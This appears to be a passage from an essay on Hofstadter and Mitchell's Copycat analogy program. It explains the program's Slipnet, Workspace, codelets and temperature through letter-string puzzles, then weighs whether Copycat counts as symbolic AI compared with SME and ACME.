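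A critic can also use the third premise against Hofstadter's own programs. The programmer has to write the small events, which means writing down regularities by hand, one level further down. If this makes a program rigid when the regularities concern thoughts, the critic can ask why it wouldn't when they concern subcognition. Hofstadter's best answer is that fixed rules do no harm at a level where nature also follows fixed rules. Gas molecules obey strict laws, yet the gas flows around any obstacle. This answer works only if the programmer has found such a level, and a program's success on its own puzzles is limited evidence of that.

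Large language models are trained neural networks that produce fluent language from an enormous number of simple numerical operations, and nobody wrote the regularities of their conversation into them. This fits Hofstadter's first two premises well, but it fits his picture of the mechanism less well, since he had expected thinking to need symbols that trigger one another back and forth. In a June 2023 interview, excerpted in the LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said it had surprised him that such thinking could arise in a network whose neurons fire in one direction only. The process as a whole does contain a loop, because the model runs again for each new word with its earlier words as input. That makes the result a little less surprising, but he had still misjudged what kind of lower level would be enough.

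### Newell on taking sides

Newell distrusted large contrasts such as "symbolic or not". In 1973 he complained that psychologists used them as substitutes for theories, and in the 1983 chapter he suspected that people often choose an approach first and look for reasons afterward, so that "what starts as rationalization ends up as analysis". He also reported that some objections were never actively debated in AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that any attempt to break the context of human action into discrete elements would fail, and Newell said that the replies from AI had not engaged with this argument. Hofstadter's complaint overlaps with Dreyfus's, but Hofstadter also offered an alternative in the form of programs that other researchers could examine.

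The chapter also helps explain why those programs are hard to classify. Newell lists five disputes that separated AI from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. AI researchers generally preferred symbols to continuous quantities, problem solving to recognition, psychology to neuroscience, performance to learning, and serial processing to parallel. Most people sided with the same field on all five, though Newell notes that a few always mix the two sides.

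Hofstadter agreed with the cyberneticists about recognition and parallel processing, but he followed mainstream AI in modeling psychology rather than neurons and in building programs that perform without learning first. He did not fully take either side on symbols versus continuous quantities, because his active symbols are distinct concepts that can be more or less active.

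## How Copycat works

Each of Copycat's concepts is a separate, named item with a level of activation that rises and falls while the program works on a puzzle. Together, the concepts make up the Slipnet, a network that serves as the program's long-term memory. The program builds its description of the current puzzle in the Workspace. The Coderack holds codelets, which are small pieces of code waiting to run.

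A run repeats the same cycle many times:

1. The program picks a codelet from the Coderack at random, with a bias toward urgent ones.
2. The codelet runs. It may examine part of the Workspace, build or remove something there, or add more codelets to the Coderack.
3. Anything new in the Workspace activates the matching concept in the Slipnet, and active concepts add codelets that search for more examples of the same thing.
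4. The program updates its temperature, a number that measures how well the description hangs together and sets how random the next choices will be.

No part of the program plans the run or directs the codelets. Mitchell and Hofstadter note in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* (1989) that almost every codelet makes some partly random choice, so the program can give different answers to the same puzzle on different runs.

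### The Slipnet

The Slipnet has about 60 nodes, one at the center of each concept. Each letter of the alphabet has a node, as do a few small numbers. Other nodes stand for relations such as "successor", "sameness" and "opposite", for positions such as "leftmost" and "middle", and for kinds of object, such as "letter" and "group". Links join related nodes, and the shorter the link, the more easily one concept can slip to the other.

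A node becomes active when a codelet finds an example of the node's concept. If a codelet records that j follows i in the alphabet, for instance, "successor" gains activation. The node passes some activation to its neighbors, more to the nearer ones, and its own activation decays over time. Once a node's activation passes a threshold, it may jump straight to full activation. Huang (2018), in *Reimplementation and Reinterpretation of the Copycat Project*, puts the threshold at 50%.

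Each concept also has a fixed number called its conceptual depth, which is roughly how far the concept is from anything the program can detect directly. Finding an a in a string takes no work, finding that one letter follows another takes a little, and finding that two things are opposites takes more. "Opposite" is therefore deeper than "successor", which is deeper than "a". For example, Huang's draft code sets the depth of a letter at 10, a number at 30, "successor" at 50, the length of a group at 60 and position in a string at 70.

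Deep concepts lose activation slowly, so a deep discovery keeps influencing the program long after a shallow one has faded. Structures based on deep concepts are stronger and more likely to survive. Deep concepts also resist slipping, which Hofstadter and Mitchell sum up in the motto "Deep stuff doesn't slip in good analogies." The program gives up surface details more readily because two situations can differ in them and still be alike in some important way.

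Hofstadter and Mitchell chose the depths themselves, and say they gave high values to concepts that they had seen recur in many kinds of situation and that had often led to the best insights. So part of what makes an answer insightful is already in the program before it is given a puzzle. The depths do not determine the answer to any particular puzzle, though, because a deep concept has no effect until codelets find an example of it, and most puzzles contain no good example of most deep concepts.

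Depth also differs from "abstractness" in Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, the basis of SME. That theory ranks concepts by logical form, so a relation between two things is always more abstract than an attribute of one thing. In Copycat, relations usually have greater depth than attributes, but not always, because Hofstadter and Mitchell judged concepts by content. They gave the attribute "alphabetic-first" (being the first letter of the alphabet) greater depth than the relation "successor" because they considered it harder to perceive.

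### Links that change length

The links in the Slipnet change length during a run. Every link has a label for the type of relationship, and the label is itself a concept in the network. "Opposite" labels the link between "left" and "right", the link between "successor" and "predecessor", and several others. When a label becomes active, all its links shorten together, which is how one slippage can lead to another.

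Suppose a codelet proposes that the left end of one string corresponds to the right end of another. If the program accepts this, the concept "opposite" becomes active. That shortens the link between "successor" and "predecessor", even though no codelet has found anything involving predecessors. The shorter link makes the program more likely to treat going forward in one string as the counterpart of going backward in the other.

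For this reason, Hofstadter and Mitchell define a concept as a region centered on its node, rather than as the node alone. The region includes each nearby node to the degree that the concept could currently slip to it. They call this region a halo and compare it to the metropolitan area around a city, which has a vague edge even though the city has official limits. "Predecessor" stays far out in the halo of "successor" in the puzzle about abc and ijk, but it may move much closer in the puzzle about aabc and ijkk.

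They also argue that a concept needs a definite center as well as a halo, because slippage is a jump from one concept to another and needs a start and an end. This is why they keep named nodes in a model whose concepts they call emergent. It is a reasonable argument for having separate concepts of some kind, but it does not show that a programmer has to supply them.

The connections in a connectionist network can also change strength, but training changes them so that the network will behave differently afterward. The links in Copycat's Slipnet, which Hofstadter and Mitchell describe as elastic, change length in response to the current puzzle and tend to return to normal when the reason for the change has gone.

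### The Workspace

At the start of a run, the Workspace contains little more than the letters of the three strings. The program has each letter's type, such as a or k, and information about which letters are neighbors and which are at the ends of their strings. Codelets then add four main kinds of structure.

| Structure | What it records | Example for aabc and ijkk |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A property of one object | The i is leftmost |
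| Bond | A relation between neighbors in one string | The j is the successor of the i |
| Group | Neighbors joined by the same kind of bond | The two k's form a sameness group |
| Bridge | A correspondence between objects in different strings | The aa corresponds to the kk |

Copycat treats a group as an object, so a group can have descriptions and bonds and can join a larger group. For example, Copycat can build ijkk into a successor group whose members are i, j and the group kk. It can also read the same string as a predecessor group that runs from right to left. It can switch between the two readings but can't hold both at once.

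A bridge is based on one or more reasons for pairing its two ends. Some reasons are identities, such as the aa and the kk both being sameness groups. Others require a slippage, as when the aa is leftmost and the kk is rightmost. Copycat ignores differences that have no short link in the Slipnet. For example, it ignores, as most people do, the fact that a and k are different letters far apart in the alphabet.

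The chance that a codelet will choose an object depends on the object's salience, which combines importance and "unhappiness". Importance is high for objects that have many descriptions involving active concepts. "Unhappiness" is the group's name for having few connections to anything else. Codelets therefore tend to choose a letter that they have not yet linked to its neighbors.

Each structure also has a strength, which depends partly on the structure itself and partly on its surroundings. A bond is stronger if its concept is deep and active and if there are similar bonds nearby. A bridge is stronger if it has many identities, if its slippages are easy, and if it resembles existing bridges. When a codelet tries to build something that conflicts with an existing structure, the program chooses between the two at random, with the odds favoring the stronger one. Most of these choices affect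 only a letter or two, but occasionally choosing the new structure undoes most of the current description. Hofstadter and Mitchell say that some of the program's most creative answers arise this way.

Hofstadter and Mitchell built some human tendencies into the Workspace and left out others. Copycat makes sameness bonds faster than successor bonds, because people see more quickly that two letters are the same than that one follows the other. It can also count the members of a small group, but it is unlikely to use the number without a good reason, and less likely to use 5 than 2. Unlike people, it does not favor reading from left to right, and it recognizes backward alphabetical order as easily as forward order. Hofstadter and Mitchell consider these human habits specific to the alphabet and say that leaving them out keeps attention on general abilities. The omission suits their purpose,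 but it is one reason the program's answers might differ from people's even if its basic mechanism were right.

### The Coderack

Building a single bond usually takes several codelets. Scout codelets estimate how promising a possible action is, and their only effect is to add more codelets to the Coderack. Effector codelets build or destroy structures. For the string mrrjjj, one scout might find that the two r's are the same and propose a bond. A second might check how well the bond would fit with existing structures, and an effector might then build it. More scouts could then evaluate grouping the two r's. Huang divides the sequence into a scout that checks whether there is any reason for the structure, a "strength-tester" that checks whether it would be strong enough, and a builder.

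Codelets are also either bottom-up or top-down. Bottom-up codelets look for anything of interest in the Workspace, and the program adds them throughout the run, whatever the puzzle. Top-down codelets look for one particular thing and come from active nodes in the Slipnet. Once the "successor" node is active, for example, it can add codelets that look for more successors. At the beginning, the Coderack contains only bottom-up codelets. As their discoveries activate concepts, top-down codelets gradually take over, and the program spends more time building on what it has already found.

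Mitchell compares this to sensory perception, in which a situation activates concepts a person already has, and those concepts then affect how the person sees the situation. The comparison also suggests a risk that the program will find whatever it is looking for. Copycat is partly protected because a top-down codelet can only propose structures that the letters support. For example, no codelet can make a sameness bond between i and j, however active "sameness" becomes.

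Every codelet has an urgency. The higher it is, the more likely the codelet is to run next, but the most urgent codelet does not automatically go first. Suppose the Coderack holds 90 codelets with an urgency of 1, all looking for successors, and one codelet with an urgency of 10 that would build a group. The urgencies total 100, so at a middling temperature the group builder has a 10% chance of running next. If the program always picked the most urgent codelet, the group builder would run immediately, and if each urgent codelet then added another, the other 90 might never run.

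Hofstadter and Mitchell use the word "pressure" for an influence, like this search for successors, that many codelets advance a little at a time. A pressure is spread across the urgencies of codelets, the activations and link lengths in the Slipnet, and the strengths of structures in the Workspace, and is not stored anywhere as a single item. The program chooses codelets at random in proportion to their urgency, so each pressure gets roughly its fair share of the run, even as the shares change.

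Hofstadter and Mitchell argue that Copycat would still be random if its codelets really ran in parallel, instead of imitating parallel processing on a computer that does one thing at a time. If every codelet had its own processor, running at a speed set by its urgency, the processors would not be synchronized. The order in which codelets changed the shared Workspace would therefore be unpredictable, without anyone having to program the randomness in. This argument shows that the order would be unpredictable in practice, but not that it would have exactly the right probabilities. That probably makes little difference to the program, since no single codelet matters much.

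### The parallel terraced scan and Hearsay II

Copycat explores many possibilities at once, but it explores the promising ones faster and further because they attract more urgent codelets. Hofstadter called this a "parallel terraced scan". "Terraced" refers to checking ideas in stages. The first stage takes little computation, so the program can try it on many ideas, including unlikely ones. Each later stage takes more computation, and only ideas that did well at the previous stage reach it.

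In the aabc puzzle, the c might correspond to the last k, to the pair kk, to the i or even to the j. Scouts can quickly check all four. The j has little in common with the c, so codelets that propose it will usually have low urgency and lead nowhere. The other three may all survive to a later stage. But the Workspace never contains more than one overall view of the puzzle, and the alternatives exist only as proposals until an effector tries to put one in place. Hofstadter and Mitchell compare this to conscious experience, in which people are aware of one view at a time even though many unconscious processes contribute to it.

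Mitchell and Hofstadter support this strategy with a result from John Holland, a computer scientist who studied adaptation. Holland considered a slot machine with two arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. A gambler who always pulls the arm that has done better so far may get stuck with the worse one after an unlucky start, while one who keeps dividing the pulls equally wastes half of them. Holland's solution is to keep trying both arms while favoring the apparently better one at an exponentially increasing rate.

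Mitchell and Hofstadter liken each way of interpreting a puzzle to an arm of a slot machine. The comparison explains well why the program should neither commit too early nor stay undecided too long. They also call their strategy optimal whenever there is too little time to explore every path, but the comparison doesn't establish this. An arm's payout rate stays the same however often the gambler pulls it, whereas in Copycat, building one structure changes how promising the others are. Copycat also relies on its own estimates of promise instead of actual winnings.

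Much of this design comes from Hearsay II, a speech-understanding program with a blackboard that the Workspace resembles. Both programs build layers of interpretation on raw material, which is sounds for Hearsay II and letters for Copycat. Hofstadter and Mitchell acknowledge this influence and say it is why Copycat's architecture reads much like a model of perception.

Hearsay II and Copycat differ mainly in how they choose what to do next. At each step, Hearsay II carried out the waiting action with the highest estimated priority, while Copycat chooses randomly from the Coderack. Copycat's steps are also very small, and Hofstadter drew on the biological cell for this part of the design. In a cell, many enzymes act locally on whatever molecules they meet, and their products lead the cell to make different enzymes. Codelets similarly build structures that lead to different codelets.

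*Analogy-Making as a Core Primitive in the Software Engineering Toolbox* (2020) likens Copycat to an automated theorem prover with a blackboard, and describes the Slipnet as a sophisticated set of heuristics that control the codelets. The comparison fits the shared work area, but a theorem prover adds statements that follow from earlier ones and normally doesn't need to withdraw them. Copycat's structures are guesses, and the program often has to tear them down to reach a good answer.

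### Temperature

Temperature runs from 0 to 100. It starts at 100, falls as codelets build strong structures that fit together, and rises again if those structures break up. It controls how random the program's decisions are, including which codelet runs next, which object a codelet examines and which of two rival structures wins.

Early in a run, the urgencies and strengths are based on very little information, so the program does not rely on them heavily. Later they are based on more, and the program follows them more closely. In an example from Hofstadter and Mitchell, a codelet chooses between two objects, one twice as salient as the other. At a middling temperature, the codelet is twice as likely to choose the more salient object. At a very high temperature, the two are almost equally likely to be chosen, and at a very low one, the odds favor the more salient object by much more than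 two to one.

At middling temperatures, then, the chance of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. A simple way to get the rest of the behavior is to raise every weight to some power *k* first:

chance of option *i* = *wᵢᵏ* ÷ (*w₁ᵏ* + *w₂ᵏ* + … + *wₙᵏ*)

Here *w* is a weight, such as an urgency or a salience, and *k* increases as the temperature falls. If two options have weights of 2 and 1, the odds in favor of the first are 2ᵏ to 1. These odds grow exponentially if *k* increases steadily, which matches Mitchell and Hofstadter's statement that randomness decreases exponentially as the temperature drops. The values of *k* below are illustrative, and Mitchell's 1993 book has the program's actual formulas and settings.

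| Temperature | Illustrative *k* | Odds | Chance of the stronger option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.5 | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| Middling | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Very low | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The name "temperature" comes from physics, by way of simulated annealing, a technique some connectionist networks use to find good solutions. In simulated annealing, the temperature also controls randomness, but it falls on a schedule fixed in advance, regardless of how the search is going. Copycat's temperature depends on what the program has built so far and can go up as well as down. According to the workshop report *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021), Mitchell has described it as a feedback mechanism and as a way to adjust the balance between exploring new options and exploiting good ones to suit the context.

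Mitchell and Hofstadter's paper shows the feedback at work in one run on the puzzle "If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to?" Codelets first connect the c with the z because both are rightmost, and the temperature drops from 100 to 76. As they find more successors, it drops to 71. They then group abc and xyz as successor groups running from left to right, build bridges between the matching letters, and describe the original change as replacing the rightmost letter by its successor. These structures all fit together, and the temperature is almost at zero. But the program cannot apply the rule, because z has no successor.

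The temperature then jumps back to 100, and structures begin to break. The node for z becomes highly active, because z caused the problem. Activation spreads to "alphabetic-last" and then to "alphabetic-first", so codelets can find a connection between the z in xyz and the a in abc. Once a bridge joins these two letters, the rest of xyz reorganizes around it. The program now treats the string as a predecessor group that runs from right to left, and the temperature falls to 60 and then lower. The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

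At that stage of the project, the program rarely found wyz. On most runs it either never built the bridge from a to z or soon destroyed it. The successful run also shows that feedback from coherence is not enough on its own. When the program got stuck, its description was about as coherent as it could be, so a temperature based on coherence alone would have stayed low. The programmers had to provide a separate response to getting stuck, which raises the temperature to 100 and gives z extra activation.

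Hofstadter and Mitchell later realized that the temperature at the end of a run also gives a rough idea of how good the answer is by the program's own standards, since a low temperature means that a lot of strong, coherent structure supports the answer. They began to record it for every run. Users today can do the same, although usually with a newer version, because the original Common Lisp code does not run without updates. The instructions for fargonauts' *Copycat*, a Python version, show sample results for ten runs on abc, abd and ppqqrr. Six runs gave ppqqss, with an average final temperature of 23.4, and four gave ppqqrs, with an average of 37.3. The first answer treats the two r's as a unit and has the lower temperature, as one would hope. But the xyz run shows that a low temperature, which measures how well a description fits together, does not guarantee that the description leads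 to an answer.

### Solving aabc and ijkk

Copycat describes the change from aabc to aabd by filling in a template of the form "Replace ___ by ___". It could fill the second blank with "d", but it prefers deep concepts, so the usual rule is "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". To get an answer, the program translates this rule so that it applies to ijkk. It changes the rule's words according to the slippages in its bridges, so different bridges produce different answers.

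| Answer | What the c corresponds to | Slippages | Translated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ijkl | The last k | None | Replace the rightmost letter by its successor |
| ijll | The pair kk | Letter to group | Replace the rightmost group by its successor |
| jjkk | The i | Rightmost to leftmost | Replace the leftmost letter by its successor |
| hjkk | The i | Rightmost to leftmost, successor to predecessor | Replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor |

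The simplest result is ijkl. A codelet can easily propose a bridge from the c to the last k, since each is a single letter at the right end of its string. If this bridge survives, the rule needs no translation, and only the last letter changes.

The two k's usually interfere with this. Copycat builds sameness bonds quickly, so codelets will probably join the k's early in the run and soon group them. The group is also at the right end of the string, and it competes with the single k to be the counterpart of the c. A bridge from the c to the group needs a slippage from "letter" to "group". If that bridge wins, the program replaces the whole group with its successor, and ijkk becomes ijll.

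To reach hjkk, the program also has to use the aa in the first string. Codelets can make this pair into a sameness group, just as they did with the kk, and a scout may then propose a bridge between the two groups. They match well because both are sameness groups with two members. But the aa is leftmost and the kk is rightmost, so the bridge needs a slippage from "leftmost" to "rightmost". If the program builds this bridge, the kk already has a partner, and a bridge from the c to the i becomes more attractive. That second bridge uses the reverse slippage, from "rightmost" to "leftmost".

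If the program stopped there, it would replace the i with its successor and answer jjkk. According to Hofstadter and Mitchell, few people who get this far choose that answer. Copycat can also go further, because the crossed bridges activate "opposite", a deep concept that stays active for a long time. "Opposite" shortens the link between "successor" and "predecessor", and the program can now easily reverse its reading of ijkk. It reads aabc from left to right as going forward through the alphabet, from aa to b to c, and ijkk from right to left as going backward, from kk to j to i. "Successor" slips to "predecessor", so the program replaces the i with h and answers hjkk.

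The same slippages would turn ijk into hjk in the simple puzzle where abc changes to abd. Hofstadter and Mitchell call that answer "downright bizarre". The Slipnet has the same concepts and links in both puzzles, but the simple puzzle has no doubled letters to suggest matching the left end of one string with the right end of the other. As a result, "opposite" has little chance of becoming active, and the link between "successor" and "predecessor" stays long.

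This example best shows what the design can do. Nobody wrote a rule telling Copycat to reverse direction when doubled letters appear at opposite ends, but its programmers supplied almost everything the reversal depends on, including the concept "opposite", its depth, the links it labels and the codelets that look for groups.

### What Copycat does not retain

Copycat keeps no record of earlier runs. At the start of each run, all the activations and link lengths return to their starting values, and the Workspace contains only the new letters. If Copycat finds hjkk and is then given the same puzzle again, it is no more likely to find hjkk the second time.

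The program also cannot form new permanent concepts. During a run, links in the Slipnet stretch and shrink, but codelets never add or remove nodes or links. A person who solved several puzzles like aabc and ijkk might start to recognize "doubled at opposite ends" as a pattern and look for it in the next puzzle. Copycat would have to rebuild the pattern each time from "group", "sameness", "leftmost", "rightmost" and "opposite".

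Copycat can adapt its concepts to a puzzle, for example by moving "successor" and "predecessor" closer together, but the change lasts only for that puzzle. Hofstadter and Mitchell agree that this is not learning in the usual sense. They say the project still concerns learning if the word includes adapting one's concepts to a new situation.

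## Does Copycat count as symbolic?

When Hofstadter and Mitchell call Copycat "neither symbolic nor connectionist", they mention two features of the program. Its answers emerge statistically from many small actions, which bears on the control test, and its concepts are spread over a network and partly probabilistic, which bears on the level test. Neither feature has much to do with whether the program builds discrete structures or who wrote its knowledge, so their statement could be true on two of the four tests and false on the others.

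The SME researchers Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) describe Copycat very differently. *Analogy just looks like high level perception* calls it a blackboard system and its codelets domain-specific rules, which start from a sparse description of three strings and add statements to it. The researchers were replying to years of criticism from Hofstadter's group and had an interest in making Copycat look ordinary, but most of what they say about its parts is accurate.

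### Structure

Copycat passes this test easily because it distinguishes letter types from letter tokens. The Slipnet has one k type, and the string ijkk contains two tokens of it. The tokens can have different descriptions, since only the second is rightmost. Similarly, one symbol in a LISP program, such as CLYDE, can appear in several expressions.

The program's groups can also nest, as when the pair kk becomes one member of the larger group ijkk. Hofstadter and Mitchell point out that sameness and one other relation are enough to make an endless variety of structures. Defenders of symbolic AI make a similar claim about combining symbols.

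In *Competing Models of Analogy* (1994), Bruce Burns and Keith Holyoak show how easily some of this knowledge translates into logical notation. Holyoak had helped create ACME, and the two wanted to see whether it could solve Copycat's puzzles. They wrote the strings as logical statements, using only concepts from the Slipnet. One statement might record that the letter type A comes before the type B, and another that a particular b is to the right of a particular a. For the puzzle in which abc changes to abd and the solver must change kji in the same way, ACME built a network of 421 units and 4,463 links. Its first answer was kjh, which is among the three most common answers from both people and Copycat.

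They did not attempt puzzles that depend on groups, which are harder to put into logic. *Analogy-Making as a Core Primitive in the Software Engineering Toolbox* gives a short formula for what abc and efg have in common: whenever one letter is just to the left of another, the second is the successor of the first. In the same paper, Sotoudeh and Thakur see no natural formula for aaabbc and ddddcccbba, so they draw a diagram instead. But the diagram still consists of separate groups joined by named relations, so the structures are just as discrete, though harder to write as formulas.

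At any moment, a bond in Copycat either exists or doesn't, although someone defending the group might rightly say that the program's structures are only guesses, with strengths that rise and fall. Copycat is also not unusual in building its own descriptions. Thomas Evans's ANALOGY, a 1960s program that *The computational modeling of analogy making* lists as symbolic, took low-level descriptions of geometric figures and worked out statements such as "P2 is inside P3" before comparing them.

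### Level

A program counts as symbolic under the level test if the items it computes on are also the items that carry meaning. Chalmers gave Copycat as an example of a subsymbolic program, but at first sight it seems to be symbolic by this test. Its Slipnet has a node called "successor", which the program treats as a single unit whenever it activates the node, uses it in bonds or replaces it with "predecessor". The same node stands for the idea of succession.

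The group replies that the node is only the core of the concept, which also includes a halo that changes with the puzzle. Hofstadter and Mitchell therefore call Copycat's concepts "emergent, rather than explicitly defined". If the concept includes both the core and the halo, no single item in the program is the concept, and Chalmers's classification makes sense.

I don't think the halo is enough to support this.

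Copycat spreads a concept over a halo of neighbors, but those neighbors are also concepts, each with its own name and meaning. The halo of "successor", for example, includes "predecessor". In the kind of network Chalmers had in mind, the pattern for "elephant" consists instead of units much smaller than a concept.

The halo is also more constrained than the word "emergent" suggests. Forbus and colleagues count 41 possible slippages and note that the programmers fixed all of them in advance.

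Pressures are a better example for Chalmers's side. Someone watching a run might say that Copycat was inclined to read ijkk backward, but no single item in the program stands for that inclination. On this test, Copycat's concepts count as symbolic but its pressures do not. Since the program builds its descriptions and its final rule out of concepts, it seems fair to call it mostly symbolic.

### Why the concepts have cores

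Hofstadter and Mitchell kept a definite core for each concept because they think slippage is impossible without one. They contrast the Slipnet with two kinds of connectionist network. In a localist network, each concept is one node, so they say it has a core but no halo. In a distributed network, each concept is a pattern over many nodes, so it is diffuse but has no explicit center. They conclude that neither kind has any counterpart to slippage.

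The claim about localist networks is too strong. ACME is localist, and its kjh answer came from matching "successor" with "predecessor", although nobody had set it to favor that match. Burns and Holyoak call such matches slippages. ACME's nodes stand for possible pairings rather than single concepts, so it isn't quite the network Hofstadter and Mitchell describe. But Copycat's Slipnet looks a lot like a localist network, with one node per concept and activation spreading along links. Copycat adds labels that change link lengths, and it uses codelets to replace one concept with another. It would be more accurate to say that a localist network needs extra machinery before its concepts can slip.

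Distributed networks can also do more than the argument allows. According to *The computational modeling of analogy making*, their representations have a natural measure of similarity, which helps them match relations that are similar but not identical. Some distributed networks can also arrive at a definite new concept, which Hofstadter and Mitchell could argue is needed in addition to similarity. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that settles into one of several stable patterns, so it has definite places to start and finish without a central node for each. Hofstadter and Mitchell come close to accepting this when they say that a name attached to a diffuse region could take the place of a core.

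Their argument does support part of the symbolic case. A concept whose core has a name or a definite location, and which a program can exchange for another concept, is very close to what Newell and Simon meant by a symbol. Hofstadter and Mitchell don't expect to find such cores among neurons, but they believe it is realistic to give concepts cores at a level between neurons and conscious thought. The core is therefore part of their theory of the mind, not just a convenience for the programmer.

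They have not conceded that explicit rules decide when Copycat replaces "rightmost" with "leftmost". A conventional symbolic program might have a rule for when to make this replacement. In Copycat, the chance of the replacement, called a slippage, depends on what codelets have already found and on which concepts are active.

### Whether the labels mean anything

Under Chalmers's definition, a symbol must also stand for something. Hofstadter denied that the labels in rival analogy programs did. He attributed the impression that they did to the "Eliza effect", people's tendency to read understanding into a computer's words. The effect is named after a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks back on them.

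Moson, in *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers*, reproduces several passages from Hofstadter's preface on the subject. Hofstadter argues that before anyone says a computer has made an analogy involving water flow, the computer should know what water is, including, for instance, that it is a liquid, that it takes the shape of its container and that wood floats on it. Otherwise the computer has only matched up "two sparse and meaningless data structures". In another passage, which appears in Harkness's *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review* (2017), he says that the program he is criticizing has no concepts and no permanent knowledge.

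The group gave the example of SME, which would find the same analogy if a user replaced "water" and "ice" with A and B throughout the input, because the words themselves play no part in the matching.

Copycat, too, would run exactly as before if its programmers renamed the "successor" node SIGMA. Mitchell defended the program by arguing that its concepts have meaning because each belongs to a network of related concepts. Burns and Holyoak replied that the same argument applies to any model in which people write the concepts and their connections by hand, including ACME.

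Forbus and colleagues accept that Hofstadter's complaint is fair for some of SME's examples, but say that Copycat's knowledge of letters is just as thin, since it could not detect that b looks like an upside-down p. They add that SME has also processed descriptions from physics programs, in which the concepts have many connections to one another. In their view, none of these programs truly refers to the outside world.

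The group also argued that an observant person who watched many runs, and kept seeing SIGMA become active when the strings contained successor groups, would soon work out what SIGMA meant. But this observer already understands succession and does all the interpreting. A similar observer might see an unknown symbol connecting ice with water in SME's input and decide that it meant "melts". The evidence could also be ambiguous, since abc is a successor group when read from left to right and a predecessor group from right to left.

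A better argument in the group's favor is that "successor" becomes active in Copycat because a codelet has found an example in the strings, while "water" appears in SME's input because a user typed it. But the codelet finds the example using links between letters that the programmers put in the Slipnet. Copycat would behave the same way if someone shuffled the alphabet in the Slipnet and the letters of every puzzle in the same way, so "successor" can mean only the next item in a fixed order.

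Copycat uses the "successor" relation to build chains, can reverse it, and gets stuck at z because nothing comes next, which covers most of what the word means. SME's use of "water" involves almost nothing that people know about water. Hofstadter's group is right that Copycat's concepts do more within the program, but this is largely because the group chose concepts that have so little meaning. It would be a mistake to credit Copycat with understanding friendship because "successor" is supposed to be an idealized version of relations like "friend of".

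Winning this argument would also make it harder for the group to deny that Copycat is symbolic. If the "successor" node really means something, then the program computes on an item that carries meaning, which is the criterion in the level test.

### Control

The group's strongest argument is that no top-level executive directs Copycat. Hofstadter and Mitchell compare a run of the program to a basketball game. Commentators describe a basket as a series of passes that ended in a shot, but players who never touched the ball also helped by drawing defenders away or blocking their path, and a single movement could have contributed to several different plays. Similarly, someone can look back over a run and pick out a process that led to the answer, but the program was not following that process as a plan, and the account would leave out many codelets that affected the result.

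Burns and Holyoak's experiment supports this, although they used it to argue for ACME. They could translate Copycat's knowledge of the strings into logical statements, but had to step in to get some answers. To get lji from kji, they made ACME favor matching the start of one string with the end of the other. To get kjj, they deleted some statements about the k and the j. Copycat reaches both answers without such help. Burns and Holyoak suggest that ACME could vary its preferences at random, and they don't think it matters much whether a model is probabilistic. They are right that randomness alone doesn't make a program nonsymbolic, since a theorem prover could choose its next step at random. But random variation would not respond to the puzzle, as Copycat's preferences do when codelets make discoveries.

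Some parts of Copycat look like central control. One procedure draws every codelet from the Coderack, and one number, the temperature, affects decisions throughout the program. But neither contains a plan for solving the puzzle, and the Coderack is a weaker form of control than Hearsay II's scheduler.

It is also reasonable to call what Copycat does a search. It builds structures, measures how well they fit together and replaces some of them, which is roughly how Newell and Simon describe heuristic search. The comparison with a theorem prover, in which the Slipnet supplies the heuristics, therefore has some force. But Copycat has no description of the answer to aim at, unlike the program in Newell and Simon's equation example, which has a description of its goal. *The computational modeling of analogy making* describes logic, planning, search and means-ends analysis as predominant in symbolic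 models, and of these Copycat has only search.

The answer to the control test also changes during a run, because processing becomes more serial and less random. At the end, the program translates an explicit rule and applies it to the new string. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe this last stage as the work of a purpose-built solver. Mitchell made a similar distinction in a 2021 talk summarized in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*, where she described the competing codelets as subsymbolic and the finding and applying of rules as symbolic. Copycat does most of the work of interpreting a puzzle before it reaches the rule, so the overall answer is "mostly no".

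### Origin

People wrote all of Copycat's permanent knowledge. Forbus and colleagues count 26 letters, 5 numbers, 26 relational predicates and 24 types of codelet, besides the 41 slippages. They especially criticize the conceptual depths and link weights. They argue that nothing outside the program constrains these numbers, so Hofstadter and Mitchell could choose whatever values made Copycat behave appealingly.

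*Overview of Copycat*, a University of Sussex lecture slide, says that Hofstadter's approach uses "a database of built-in rules rather than examples" and that codelets are his name for the rules. This fairly summarizes where the program's knowledge came from. A codelet that proposes a bond when it finds two identical neighbors is much like an if-then rule. But the same 24 types of codelet work on every puzzle, and their proposals often fail. The slide could easily give readers the wrong impression that the rules contain the solutions, or that the program simply applies whichever rule fits.

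The group can fairly say that it wrote this knowledge once, whereas SME needs a new description for each situation. This difference is important, but both programs still depend on knowledge that people wrote.

Handwritten codelets also limit which answers Copycat can find. Told that abc changes to abd and asked to change mrrjjj in the same way, people quite often answer mrsjjk, replacing every third letter with its successor. Burns and Holyoak point out that Copycat can't produce this answer because it has no procedure for linking every third letter. A few people change kji to kjl, putting the successor of k in place of i. Copycat can't produce this answer either, because it would have to slip from one end of the string to the other and back again.

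A program like Copycat might not have to be handwritten. When someone at the 2021 talk asked whether a program could learn the concept network, Mitchell suggested that a method for generating programs automatically might help, though it was still limited and needed a lot of search. A Copycat with a learned Slipnet could get the same results on the other three tests.

### Using symbols and being GOFAI

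| Test | Answer | Main reason | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Yes | It builds nested groups out of letter tokens | The structures are provisional |
| Level | Mostly yes | It handles named concepts as units | No single item stands for a pressure |
| Control | Mostly no | Nothing in the program plans the run | It ends by applying an explicit rule |
| Origin | Yes | People wrote the concepts, links and codelets | The same knowledge serves every puzzle |

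Copycat uses symbols. It creates, modifies and destroys structures made from discrete items that stand for things, at least within its small world of letters. Its results are close to those for Hearsay II, and Newell's description of that program's parts as "fundamentally symbolic" would also fit Copycat's codelets.

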